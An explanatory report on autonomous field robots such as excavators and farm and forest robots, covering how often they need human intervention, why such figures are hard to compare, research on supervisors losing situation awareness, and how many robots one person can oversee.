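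On farms, a failure rate per plant can be more useful than one per hour. The planting robot Agibot missed 3 of its 55 targets. At that rate, a field of 100,000 plants would have roughly 5,500 gaps. A farmer can infer little from this miss rate about how often the robot would need help, and would need both figures to decide whether to leave it alone for the afternoon.

### Why digging is harder than driving

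Unlike a car, an excavator changes the ground it works on with every scoop. Move the Needle's *Bedrock Robotics raises $600 million as autonomous excavators enter paid service* (2026) points out that the software then has to interpret the new surface before the next scoop. A map that was accurate a minute ago may now be wrong where the machine is working.

Lee and colleagues dealt with this on CraterGrader, their small levelling robot, by recording how uncertain each part of the map was. The map is a grid, and each square has an estimated height and a variance, which is large when the height is uncertain. When the camera measures a square again, the software moves the estimate part of the way towards the new measurement. In the standard version of this method, called a Kalman filter, the size of the move is:

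share of the difference = (map variance) / (map variance + measurement variance)

If the map variance is 1 and the measurement variance is 4, the estimate moves only 20% of the way toward a new measurement, because the map is more reliable. When the robot drives over the square or scrapes it, the software increases the map variance. If the map variance rises to 16, the next measurement moves the estimate 80% of the way. The robot relies mostly on its map where the ground is undisturbed and on new measurements where it has just been working.

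Digging also destroys landmarks. A robot on the Moon could navigate by craters, but this one's job was to remove them, and a perfectly finished site would have no features at all. Lee and colleagues therefore placed a surveying instrument outside the work area. It tracked a reflector on the robot's mast to within millimetres, 7 to 10 times a second. Comparing these positions with how far the wheels had turned also showed how much they were slipping.

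The forces on the blade are harder to predict than the shape of the ground. Two patches of soil that look the same to a camera can resist a blade very differently if one is more tightly packed, wetter or full of stones. On flat ground, CraterGrader could pull with 138 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms, and its wheels would spin if the soil pushed back harder than that. Its blade could move up and down quickly, so the robot could cut less deeply when it slipped and free itself if its underside got stuck on a mound.

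Bigger machines can apply more force, but they still can't sense what is below the surface. Grütter and colleagues' boulder-digging excavator also did worse in hard soil.

Lee and colleagues describe CraterGrader's operation as fully autonomous but don't report an intervention count. Even with no interventions, its five half-hour runs would only show that the mean time between interventions is at least about 50 minutes, at 95% confidence. That figure would apply to only one kind of site, since the team worked in clean sand and used a mould to make the same crater every time. They left rock picking to future work.

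### Excavators with nobody in the cab

Published trials of full-sized machines rarely measure the same thing. Grütter and colleagues counted the rocks their excavator picked up, while the results for HEAP's stone wall give the number of stones placed, the time per stone and the placement error. Only the *ADAPT* trial, which used a forklift, reported interventions over time. A contractor could use the first two results to estimate the quality and speed of the work, but not how often the machine would need human help.

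Some companies have started to put autonomous excavators on commercial sites. Thibault (2026) writes in *New construction robots gain traction on jobsites* that small, adaptable machines for repetitive tasks have long had the most success, but that this is beginning to change. The most prominent of these companies is Bedrock Robotics, which former engineers from the self-driving car company Waymo helped found in San Francisco in 2024. It adds sensors and a computer to ordinary excavators and says installation takes less than a day.

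Bedrock began with repetitive work. ENR's *Bedrock Robotics Moves Earth With Autonomous Excavators* describes its machines loading more than 65,000 cubic yards (about 50,000 cubic metres) of earth and rock into trucks on a 130-acre factory site in the American Southwest. A director at Sundt, the contractor, told ENR that the work was "a very similar task 12 hours a day, seven days a week". The excavator scooped from a prepared pile, and people drove the trucks and positioned them next to it. Sundt planned to move about 700,000 cubic yards in total and said the autonomous machines accounted for about 10% of the equipment use on the site.

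Bedrock took the operator out of its excavators' cabs after a year of testing with people supervising on site. *Bedrock Robotics' first operator-free excavator deployments take off* (Oitzman, 2026) lists three projects: a water treatment plant in Nevada with Sundt, a very large earthmoving site in Texas with Champion Site Prep, and a 1.2-million-cubic-yard site with Zachry Construction. The excavators clear earth, move it from high ground to low ground, and make rough cuts before more detailed work. The operator-free work became paid in August 2026. By October, investors valued the company at $4.1 billion (Dina, 2026, *Bedrock Robotics raises $600M at a $4.1bn valuation for robot diggers*).

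When the excavator's cab is empty, a site manager still sets the plan, and crews still arrange access and traffic around the machine. The excavator checks whether it is making progress, and "it'll call home if it gets stuck", Bedrock's technology chief, Kevin Peterson, told Oitzman. Bedrock also says that a person remains "in the loop", but doesn't specify how many machines that person looks after. The excavator would be at about point 7 on the scale of Beer, Fisk and Rogers, because it requests help itself. It would report a stoppage but not an error that doesn't stop it, such as digging accurately in the wrong place.

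Oitzman, ENR and Move the Needle do not give an intervention rate for these machines. An excavator on Sundt's schedule works 84 hours a week, so it would need help 84 times a week at one intervention an hour, about 10 times at one every 8 hours, and about once at one every 72 hours of work. One person could easily look after several machines that needed help about once a week, but would struggle with even two or three that needed it every hour.

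Bedrock's choice of tasks probably keeps the intervention rate down. When a machine loads trucks from a pile, a badly aimed scoop matters little because the next one can collect what it missed. Trenching leaves less room for error because the machine has to follow a set path and depth. Haydon, another Bedrock customer, plans to test autonomous trenching. The engineering company Bechtel has already used Built Robotics excavators to dig trenches for solar farms in Texas, ENR reports. On another solar project, in western New York, autonomous loaders from Moog delivered panels to the installers. ENR gives no intervention rates for these machines either.

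### Why the figures are hard to compare

Put side by side, the available intervention figures look like a ranking:

| Robot | Time per intervention | Distance per intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Forest robot, June undergrowth | 1.6 minutes | 33 m |
| Forest robot, all missions | 2.5 minutes | 62 m |
| Best method in *Distilling Global Traversability Priors for Image-based Affordance Prediction in Off-road Environments* | 2.7 minutes | – |
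| RACER, first-phase target | 6.7 minutes | 2,000 m |
| ADAPT forklift | 12 minutes | – |

How robots compare depends on whether the need for help is measured by time or by distance. RACER's target is 2.6 times as good as the forest robot's overall average by time, but 32 times as good by distance, because RACER's vehicles are much faster. Distance makes sense for a vehicle that has to get somewhere, but time is more relevant for a person who has to stay on call.

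Definitions of an intervention differ even more. In *TravSUITE* (2026), another set of off-road driving tests, an intervention is any correction by the safety operator, who drives the robot past the obstacle and then hands back control. *TravSUITE* reports collisions separately, because better planning could fix many cases where the robot stops making progress, but not a collision. In *Model Predictive Control for Aggressive Driving Over Uneven Terrain*, an intervention is a manual manoeuvre, such as a sudden stop, after a poor or dangerous decision. A robot getting gently stuck might therefore count as an intervention only under the first definition.

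Some interventions involve no human. *Safety Monitor for Off-Road Planning with Uncertainty Bounded Bekker Costs* (2025) simulates a vehicle on soft soil, with software that slows it down or changes its route if it might sink or roll over. The developers call each of these actions an intervention. The most cautious setting made the vehicle safer but slower, with 9 interventions instead of none, 1 dangerous moment instead of 12, and a trip of 39.5 seconds instead of 25. Bedrock's excavators also stop automatically when a person comes too close, and wait until the area is clear. On a busy site this could happen all day without a human intervening.

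Percentages have their own conventions. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) estimated how much of the time software could drive a car by assuming that every intervention takes six seconds:

autonomy = 1 − (number of interventions × 6 seconds) / (total time in seconds)

For the forest missions, the formula gives 1 − (67 × 6) / 10,228, or 96%. The measured figure was lower, about 90%, because a typical rescue in the forest took longer than six seconds. The formula therefore gives a manual share of about 4%, less than half the measured share of about 10%.

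Intervention counts also depend on the person supervising the robot. *Multimodal End-to-End Learning for Autonomous Steering in Adverse Road and Weather Conditions* (2020), which tested self-steering cars partly on a steep gravel road, allows for an error of one intervention in its counts because the test driver's tolerance for unreliable steering varied between drives. An error of one hardly matters in a count of 67, but a count of two could mean anywhere from one to three interventions.

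A robot's intervention rate overstates its need for help if the operator is cautious and understates it if the ground is easy. The Swiss forest plot and Bedrock's prepared piles were both sensible choices, but we can't infer much from either result about harder sites. RACER's Texas test was better in this respect because the teams had never seen the ground. Intervention rates from that test would have been very useful, but they were not published.

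Some of these problems are fairly easy to solve. *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics* (2020) analysed an autonomous vehicle that delivered mail around the University of California, San Diego. Its developers measured how long and how far the vehicle went without assistance, and separately how much it then depended on the driver. They also plotted the interventions on a map. A similar map for a field robot would show a buyer whether 20 interventions happened in 20 different places or all at the same muddy gate.

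## Can a human supervisor take over when the robot fails?

On the forest missions, all 67 interventions came from a safety operator who was already following the robot. A robot that needs help once a day won't get that much attention. When it stops, its supervisor may be busy with something else and have only a rough idea of where it is, what it was doing and what has gone wrong.

Pilots and control-room operators have had to take over from failing automation for decades, so most of the evidence comes from them or from students using simulators. Much of it concerns situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening in a system, understanding it and anticipating what comes next.

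### How supervisors lose track

In a 1995 experiment, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules to reach decisions. When the program failed, people with poor situation awareness took longer to decide for themselves. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was a shift from active to passive thinking. Someone can approve a route without knowing the alternatives they would have had to compare if they had planned it themselves.

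The decline often starts when the supervisor checks the robot less often. Suppose a weeding robot works for weeks without trouble, and the farmer starts checking it every hour instead of every ten minutes. This is a sensible use of time, because almost every check found nothing. But a fault that starts at a random moment now goes unnoticed for an average of 30 minutes instead of 5.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe two earlier experiments in which participants looked after a simulated life-support system while a program diagnosed its faults. Participants could check each diagnosis against other readings, but when the program got one wrong, 21% of them in one experiment and 75% in the other accepted it. Most of those who accepted it had not checked the diagnosis properly. People who had never seen the program fail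 were especially likely to skip the checks.

A supervisor who rarely checks also stops following what the machine is doing. Wickens (2021) explains in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* that people remember their own actions better than actions they only watch, and that many automated systems don't show what they are doing or why. Checking isn't always enough either. Manzey and colleagues found signs that some people opened a reading that contradicted the program, then dismissed it or failed to take it in.

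When the machine fails, the supervisor has to work out the situation from scratch, which takes time. A supervisor relying on outdated information may also take the wrong action. If an excavator stalls, for example, its supervisor might assume that the bucket has hit a rock and try to dig around it. But if the machine's position estimate has drifted, the excavator may be two metres off the planned line and pushing against a pipe.

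Lack of practice makes this worse. A supervisor whose robot needs help every 8 working hours rescues it about five times in a 40-hour week. If the robot improves and needs help only every 72 working hours, the supervisor rescues it about once every nine shifts and may forget how to drive it. Wickens adds that people respond worst to the first failure, because they don't expect it at all.

### Do people cope worse when more is automated?

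The lumberjack effect is the claim that more automation improves routine performance but makes performance worse when the automation fails. Wickens calls it that because taller trees fall harder.

The main evidence is the 2014 review by Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey. They gathered 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The experiments used different tasks and measurements, so the reviewers ranked the conditions within each one and calculated a correlation called Kendall's tau:

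τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (number of pairs)

Suppose an experiment compares low, medium and high automation. If performance improves at each step, all three pairs are in the same order and τ is 1. If medium automation gives the best performance and high automation comes second, two pairs are in the same order and one is reversed, so τ is 0.33. The reviewers treated differences that were not statistically significant as ties, which require a small adjustment to the formula.

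| Measure | Number of experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |

All four averages are in the direction that the lumberjack effect predicts. According to the review, nine experiments measured performance both before and after a breakdown, and in eight of them more automation helped routine performance more than it helped recovery.

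These correlations measure how consistently performance changed, not how much it changed. A value of −0.34 could come from people responding one second later or from people crashing the machine. The evidence is also weaker for recovery than for routine work. The reviewers used one-sided tests, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. With ordinary two-sided tests, the routine benefit would still be clearly significant, but the losses in awareness and recovery would miss the usual 5% threshold.

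In the review, the largest losses occurred when automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do, as when a weeding robot starts choosing which weeds to spray. Across six experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, the correlation between degree of automation and performance was +0.68 in routine operation and −0.90 after a breakdown.

The −0.90 appears to rest on only two of the six experiments, with correlations of −0.82 and −1. Manzey's group in Berlin ran both. In one, 56 engineering students looked after the simulated life-support system. Some worked without help, while others had a program that diagnosed faults, one that also recommended repairs, or one that carried out the repairs once a student approved them. Students had trouble returning to manual work only after using the program that carried out the repairs. This places the drop between choosing an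 action and performing it, one step later than the review does. With all three programs, some students accepted wrong diagnoses uncritically.

The review therefore supports the general direction of the lumberjack effect better than it supports an exact boundary. It gives some reason to keep a field robot's supervisor involved in decisions if that person may have to take over.

### A robot arm with the wrong coordinates

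*Stages and Levels of Automation in Support of Space Teleoperations* (Li, Wickens, Sarter and Sebok, 2014) reports the experiment closest to field robotics. The 36 participants operated a simulated version of the robot arms that astronauts use. They had to move the arm to a target without hitting anything, using views from three cameras.

Participants steered the arm by hand, with or without an orange line showing the path to the target, or watched an autopilot follow that line. They practised for several hours with automation that worked perfectly. The first six trials of the experiment also went well. On the seventh, the target coordinates were wrong, so the orange line led into a table. The warning for nearby hazards failed at the same time.

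People steering without the line also received the wrong coordinates, so everyone had to notice from the camera views that the arm was going the wrong way.

On the trials that went well, the autopilot produced the fastest and most accurate results. On the seventh trial, it produced the worst, measured by collisions with the table and entries into a forbidden zone. The orange line improved routine performance and made results only slightly worse when it was wrong. The researchers concluded that a medium stage of automation was preferable.

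Wickens's team also built a model to predict where operators look. They assumed that people look more often at displays that are noticeable, useful and likely to change, and less often at those that take effort to reach. The model's predictions of how often people would miss the failure correlated at 0.97 with the results, but this is limited evidence because there were only three data points, one for each way of controlling the arm. People also did worse than the model predicted. Wickens suggests that they looked at the right display without paying attention to it.

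The same kind of fault occurs in field robots. In the *DeepInsight II* run described earlier, the robot's position estimate drifted while both software modules reported success. An excavator with this fault could dig a well-formed trench in the wrong place, and its supervisor would have to notice the error from the cameras.

However, the robot-arm experiment gave each group the same failure on the same trial. That is a fair way to compare how people react, but more capable field robots may also fail less often. The overall result depends on both:

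badly handled failures = (number of failures) × (share that the supervisor handles badly)

The lumberjack effect can be real without making the robot and supervisor less reliable as a team. Suppose a robot needs help 100 times a month and its supervisor mishandles 5% of those cases, or five a month. A more autonomous version needs help only 10 times a month, but its supervisor is out of practice and mishandles 30% of cases, or three a month. The second robot would have more mishandled cases than the first only if its supervisor mishandled more than half of the 10. It could still do more damage overall if its rarer failures were more serious.

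### Would trained professionals do better?

Most participants in the reviewed experiments were students, who learned the task shortly before the test. Professionals know their systems far better and train for emergencies. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale control room simulator.

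Eight crews worked with a computer system that helped them follow operating procedures. Each crew used it at four degrees of automation, starting with fully manual work. A pressure relief valve stuck open during a routine test, and the crew had to notice this and close another valve to block the leak. The stuck valve caused trouble again during a later disturbance and when the reactor shut down.

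More automation didn't significantly affect the crews' workload or how well they handled the failure. Their situation awareness went up, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex workplaces.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, accepted that the field needed realistic experiments but raised five objections to this one ("DOA" means degree of automation). The most basic was that the automation hadn't failed. A valve broke, but the computer system helping the crew kept working. More help from a working system could easily make a crew better at handling a broken valve.

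Jamieson and Skraaning's own publications show how unclear the distinction is. In a 2018 table that appears to cover the same experiment, they listed the crews' results under routine performance, but by 2020 they were using the results as evidence about performance after a failure.

Skraaning and Jamieson returned to the question in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), arguing that researchers define automation failure either too narrowly or too broadly. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, false sensor readings triggered an automatic function that pushed the aircraft's nose down, as programmed. A narrow definition might not count this as an automation failure, even though the pilots had to deal with it. The paper calls such cases systemic failures and distinguishes them from elementary ones, such as a program crash or a loss of power.

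The journal published 15 commentaries on the article. Endsley agreed with Skraaning and Jamieson that the stuck valve was representative of many automation failures but rejected their wider conclusions. Kanaan and Donmez looked at experiments on automated driving and found only two that used a systemic failure. Many of the experiments tested similar situations in which the driver had to take over.

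The broader definition suits field robots better. A robot that mistakes tall grass for a wall, or follows a map that has shifted by half a metre, may have no broken parts or software bugs. On this point, the nuclear experiment is more relevant to robots than Wickens and colleagues allow.

Their objection to the awareness measure is stronger. After each scenario, the operators rated how important eight plant readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues point out that knowing a valve is important is different from knowing whether it is open. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the crews had dealt with the valve repeatedly during the scenario, so the ratings reflected an understanding built up while working. That may be true, but a person taking over a machine needs to know its current state, which the ratings didn't measure directly.

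Another nuclear experiment found the reverse. Tao (2021) tested automated emergency procedures and reported that high automation led to good performance and lower mental workload, but reduced situation awareness. Together, the two results suggest that automation doesn't always change awareness in the same direction, even within one industry.

The experiment had only eight crews, so it could also have lacked statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. A real decline in performance could have gone undetected. Jamieson and Skraaning later added data from two more scenarios and still found no significant effect on response time or task performance. They put the power of this larger analysis at 94%, so its result makes a large effect less likely. But that figure depends on the effect size they assumed, and a smaller decline could still matter in an emergency.

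Wickens and colleagues also thought the crews' own ratings deserved more weight. The crews reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased, even though their measured performance didn't change. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the crews might have been unused to the new system or disliked it. Shayne Loft, a psychologist who joined the 2024 exchange, considered the ratings important because experts may sense they are close to their limits before their performance drops.

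The remaining objection was that the experiment didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't show a trade-off between routine work and failures. This is correct, but it doesn't explain why the crews didn't get worse at handling the valve. Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusions in *The Harder They Fall* (2020), their reply to the five objections.

The other experiments with non-students are inconclusive. Of the five in Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 table, only one has a result for performance after the automation breaks down, and it found no significant effect. Endsley noted that some of these experiments were tiny, including one with six participants and another with three for each level of automation. The table scores a non-significant result as zero, but with so few people, zero may only mean that the experiment was too small to detect an effect.

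Endsley also cited a list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents related to automation, and classified 58% of them as involving pilots who were out of the loop or had poor situation awareness. The problem therefore affects experienced professionals too, but the list can't be used to estimate how often, because it leaves out flights on which pilots noticed a fault and corrected it.

The disagreement is partly about what the lumberjack effect means. Endsley treats it as probabilistic, so one experiment without the effect doesn't refute it. Jamieson and Skraaning read it as a prediction that should hold wherever automation increases, so realistic counterexamples are a serious problem for it. The nuclear experiment is good evidence against this stronger version, but it gives little reason to assume that trained supervisors are immune to the effect.

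In a more recent study of nuclear procedures, *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant*, Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025) examined how the level of automation affects workload and trust. Both may influence how well people take over, but neither is a direct measure of it.

### Better displays

If supervisors struggle because they can't see what the automation is doing, a better display should help. Wickens describes experiments by Fitri Trapsilawati in Singapore with 48 people who had air traffic control experience. A program recommended how to keep aircraft apart. After several rounds of good advice, it recommended a manoeuvre that would bring two aircraft too close together.

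Performance dropped sharply on this first failure, despite the participants' experience. Half of them had a display showing the aircraft's heights from the side, in addition to the ordinary radar screen. This group coped much better with the bad advice than the others did, and slightly better with the good advice. Their answers to questions about the aircraft also showed better situation awareness.

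The display worked by showing people the raw information they needed to judge the advice. On an excavator, the equivalent might be a side view of the bucket, the planned trench and any known pipes. This view would need more than one source of information. If the display and the digging software both use the same drifting position estimate, the trench will look correctly placed on the screen even when it isn't. In the robot-arm experiment, the orange line was wrong for the same reason.

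Trapsilawati's experiments didn't include a failure of the less automated aid, which only warns of a conflict. Wickens acknowledges that no one has yet fully tested whether displays remove the lumberjack effect.

### What is different outdoors?

Most field robots can stop, which is a big advantage over aircraft, where a pilot who is slow to understand a problem may crash. A weeding robot that halts in its row, for example, can usually wait. When a robot detects its own problem, stops and sends an alert, the supervisor doesn't have to notice the failure and has time to understand it.

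Being out of the loop then mostly causes delay, which is expensive for a contractor but not dangerous. With a three-minute rescue after each hour of work, the trench-digging excavator is available 95% of the time. If its supervisor needs another five minutes to work out what happened, availability falls to 60/68, or 88%.

Stopping doesn't always help. A robot sinking into a bog goes deeper while it waits, and a stationary machine can block the only road on a site. A robot also has to detect a problem before it can stop in response. When it doesn't, the supervisor is in much the same position as the people watching the robot arm's autopilot.

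Speed makes a late takeover more serious. The distance a machine covers before a supervisor's command takes effect is:

distance = speed × (time to notice + time to understand + signal delay)

If a remote supervisor takes eight seconds to notice and understand a problem, a vehicle driving off road at 18 km/h covers 40 metres in that time, even with no signal delay, and each extra second adds 5 metres. A farm robot moving at half a metre per second covers 4 metres in the same eight seconds. A remote supervisor therefore can't be the main protection against collisions at speed, and the vehicle needs to detect obstacles and brake on its own.

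Remote supervisors also get less information than operators in a control room. A nuclear crew has many displays of the plant's state, and its members can talk to each other. A remote supervisor may have only a few camera views and a poor radio link. HEAP's remote operators couldn't feel whether the excavator's wheels were on the ground, and one of the supervisor's five attempts to take over the underground robots failed because the connection was failing. *Robot, Take the Joystick* (Smith, Mott and Williams) describes a similar situation in space, where robots work in poorly known places and operators on Earth face communication delays. Regaining awareness is probably harder under these conditions than it was in the nuclear simulator.

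An operator is more likely to lose track of what a robot is doing when it runs for days without needing help. The forest robot needed help every 2.5 minutes on average, so its operator had little chance to lose track and plenty of practice at taking over. This fits Loft's observation that people often miss the first failure of an automated system but get better at detecting later ones. Most experiments include several failures in one session, so they may underestimate how badly people handle a failure that comes once a month.

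Outdoor failures are sometimes easier to predict than failures in experiments. Loft notes that experiments usually make automation fail at random, whereas professionals learn which conditions cause trouble. A farmer might learn that the robot gets lost near the metal barn and watch it more closely there. This works for recurring problems, but not for a hidden hole in a bog or a fault introduced by a recent software update.

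Training can show supervisors some of the failures they haven't seen on the job. Manzey and colleagues found that seeing an automated aid fail changed how much people trusted and checked it more than a run of good results did. None of the 18 experiments that Onnasch and colleagues reviewed had trained people specifically for a first failure. A contractor could try this cheaply on a practice site by shifting the planned trench half a metre without telling the supervisor, then timing how long the excavator digs before anyone stops it.

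## How much supervision gives the best result, and how many robots can one person oversee?

The right number of robots for one person to oversee depends on how quickly a robot's work gets worse when unattended and how long a person needs to correct it. Watching one robot all day saves no labour, but a person responsible for twenty may not know what any of them is doing.

### What happens when nobody attends to the robot?

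Neglect tolerance is how long a person can leave a robot unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. It can be much shorter than the mean time between interventions, because performance may drop long before anyone steps in. For example, a mower may keep running without intervention while going back and forth over grass it has already cut.

In *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy*, Goodrich, Olsen and colleagues (2001) sketched curves of a robot's effectiveness against the time it is left unattended. The curve for a remote-controlled robot starts high and drops almost vertically, since the robot does nothing useful once its driver looks away. The curve for a fully autonomous robot is flat but starts lower, because they expected it to handle a narrower range of tasks. The curve for a robot following waypoints starts between the two, stays level until the robot runs out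 of waypoints, and then drops.

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, measured curves like these. They had 40 students guide simulated robots through mazes, and kept pulling them away to do arithmetic or look after a second robot. They scored each robot from moment to moment:

performance = (progress made towards the goal) / (progress possible at top speed on the best route)

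After 30 seconds unattended, a robot with a list of waypoints was still performing at about 40% of its capacity. Robots steered by joystick, or told only what to do at the next junction, were at or close to zero.

The researchers then had eight students test the two more autonomous methods on a real robot in a condemned building. With waypoints, performance again fell less when the robot was neglected, but peak performance was higher when students directed it junction by junction. This was mainly because the robot's estimate of its own position was imprecise, so waypoints placed on the map were in the wrong places. A robot in a forest could have the same problem.

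Harder terrain lowers the curve and makes it fall sooner. In *Measuring the Intelligence of a Robot and its Interface*, Crandall and Goodrich estimated a maze's difficulty from its junctions and clutter, and noted that some ways of controlling a robot cope with difficulty better than others. In *Reduction of User Interaction by Autonomy*, Morfopoulos, McHenry and Matthies tested a small tracked robot on two outdoor courses at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The robot drove itself for an average of 15 to 19 seconds at a time on paved roads, and 10 to 13 seconds on a course with grass, a kerb and stairs. Some of the difference was because the road course was straighter.

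### Calculating fan-out

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can supervise effectively. Crandall and colleagues calculate an upper limit on fan-out from two averages. Neglect time is how long a robot can work before it needs attention, and interaction time is how long a person then spends restoring it to peak performance.

Suppose each robot can work alone for 12 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention. While the first robot works alone, the person has time to attend to three others, which makes four in total. In general:

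fan-out = (neglect time / interaction time) + 1

If the robots differ, each one's neglect time must be at least as long as the combined interaction times of all the others, so one demanding robot can make a team unworkable. A weeding robot that can work alone for only five minutes can't share an operator with an excavator that takes eight minutes to rescue, even if the excavator rarely needs rescuing.

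The number of robots one person can oversee also depends on the standard of work the owner will accept. A farmer who accepts slower weeding can leave each robot alone for longer and so oversee more of them.

The limit can be far too high. The trench-digging excavator works for an hour and then needs a three-minute remote rescue, so the formula gives 60/3 + 1 = 21 excavators per supervisor, ignoring the time spent approving plans. But a supervisor who has been busy with other machines may need five minutes to work out what has happened before starting the rescue. That raises interaction time to eight minutes and lowers fan-out to 60/8 + 1 = 8.5, or eight whole excavators.

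Even eight is too many if the machines don't take turns. Under the exponential model, while the supervisor spends eight minutes on one excavator, the chance that at least one of the other seven stops is:

1 − exp(−7 × 8/60) ≈ 61%

That machine then has to wait. Standard queueing formulas show how the waits add up, assuming that the length of a rescue also varies at random around eight minutes:

| Excavators per supervisor | Average wait before help starts | Share of time each one digs | Average number digging |
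|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 88% | 0.9 |
| 4 | 3 minutes | 84% | 3.4 |
| 5 | 5 minutes | 82% | 4.1 |
| 8 | 13 minutes | 74% | 5.9 |
| 21 | 100 minutes | 36% | 7.5 |

A contractor who wants every excavator digging at least 80% of the time should give this supervisor five excavators. Going from 8 excavators to 21 would add fewer than two working machines on average. Real sites could be worse, because a downpour might stop several excavators at once.

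People can also do better than such calculations predict. Crandall and colleagues used data from 13 people to predict how well others would manage three robots at once, then tested 24 people. The predictions were close in simple mazes, but in complex mazes where robots needed directions at each junction, people finished much sooner than predicted. They had parked robots in different parts of the maze and used whichever was nearest when a new goal appeared.

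This worked because any robot could collect any goal and people were willing to ignore some of their robots. A farmer with several identical weeding robots could do something similar. It wouldn't help a contractor whose three excavators each have their own trench to finish.

### Do robots do better with a supervisor?

A common view is that the best level of supervision lies between constant control and none. In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022), Robinson, Williams and colleagues tested part of this view with robots that CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, had entered in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground search competition.

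They first reviewed four one-hour practice missions in caves. Operators had driven the robots by remote control less than 4% of the time, mostly to send them to new areas, and this led to two extra finds. Because the operators were involved so little, the researchers wondered how much they were contributing.

They then ran 12 half-hour missions on an obstacle course in Brisbane, with three or four tracked and legged robots each time. The robots had to find 16 objects, such as ropes, drills and a mannequin, and locate each to within 5 metres. In half the missions, an expert operator could direct the robots. In the other half, the operator could only confirm objects the robots reported, while people on the course stood ready to press an emergency stop.

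| | Operator directing | Robots alone |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found, out of 96 | 90 (94%) | 81 (84%) |
| Ground covered | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² |
| Average time to first find | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |
| Safety events | 2 | 3 |
| Robot time per safety event | 563 minutes | 371 minutes |

In the directed missions, the robots spent about 70% of the time in what the team calls directed autonomy, in which the operator assigned a task or marked an area as a priority and the robots worked out among themselves how to do it. Remote driving averaged about two minutes per mission.

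The extra finds are reasonable evidence that some direction helps. The safety result is much weaker because there were only five events, split two and three, which is as even as five can be. There were only two operators, each with about 100 hours of experience, and each always did the directed mission before the autonomous one on the same course. They already knew the course when they confirmed the autonomous robots' finds, which may have made the robots look better. Wear on the robots would have made them look worse.

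The benefit was also uneven. In one pair of missions, an added obstacle left only a narrow gap. The operator got the robots through it, but they made little progress there on their own. In the last four missions, the robots covered equivalent ground with or without an operator's direction. In one pair of these missions, they found all 16 objects four minutes sooner without the operator. An operator seems to matter most when the robots meet something they handle badly, and much less in routine conditions.

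Operators rated missions as more demanding when they directed the robots. They were also slower to look at the objects the robots reported, taking 1 minute 43 seconds on average, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds when they had no robots to direct.

Watching the robots work alone made the operators less inclined to interfere. One concluded that it was best to "leave them be, unless there's a clear-cut reason why you should intervene". That operator recalled an earlier cave mission when operators took over because they didn't trust the autonomy, causing robots to roll over and damage their hardware. The other operator admitted to intervening more on one run partly because of a bad mood. Trusting the robots more may prevent needless interventions, but if the lumberjack effect applies, it could leave operators less ready for a serious failure.

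These operators were experts, and less experienced people may add nothing. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* tested this with 27 people and a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. Each person could intervene once per tunnel by placing waypoints. The researchers then ran the simulation forward and compared how much ground the robot covered with and without the person's help.

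Robots covered significantly more ground after help from expert or intermediate users than they did alone. Help from novices made no significant difference. Novices stepped in earlier, and in one tunnel both novices and intermediates sent the robot into a narrow passage that it couldn't handle well. Yet novices rated their confidence at 7 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for experts and 4.2 for intermediates.

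In one tunnel, the robot did best with no help. It worked well until late in the mission, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a shorter, unexplored one. Only a few people noticed this mistake, and most intervened for other reasons. The study had just five experts, and allowing exactly one intervention per tunnel may have encouraged people to use it. Still, the result suggests that a contractor can't assume adding a supervisor will always improve a robot's performance.

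Most participants, especially novices, wanted the robot to ask for help when it needed it. This would avoid many premature interventions, but it wouldn't have helped with the wrong choice of tunnel, which the robot had no reason to report.

### Who decides when to switch?

In the cases so far, the person has decided when to take over. In variable autonomy, control shifts between person and robot during the task, and software can decide when some of those shifts happen. In *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots*, Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021) built a controller that lets either the person or the software switch between joystick driving and autonomous navigation.

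The controller continually calculates how fast the robot would be moving towards its goal under ideal conditions, and subtracts its actual speed. A brief shortfall may mean nothing, so the controller keeps a running average:

new average = 0.06 × (latest shortfall) + 0.94 × (old average)

When the average reaches about 0.07 metres per second, the controller switches driving from the person to the robot, or from the robot to the person. The researchers chose these numbers by replaying earlier trials and finding the values that best matched when people had decided to switch.

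When a robot suddenly gets stuck, the controller counts the shortfall as 0.1 metres per second. After n readings, the average shortfall is 0.1 × (1 − 0.94ⁿ), which passes 0.07 metres per second at the 20th reading. The controller makes an exception if the robot is reversing, because the person or software in charge is probably already trying to free it.

In a simulation, 16 people drove a robot through a course while doing a second task. They finished in an average of 374 seconds when both they and the software could switch modes, 392 seconds when only the software could, and 418 seconds when only the people could. They also found the driving less demanding when the software could switch. But the same people had done the 418-second test seven months earlier, so some of the improvement may be due to practice.

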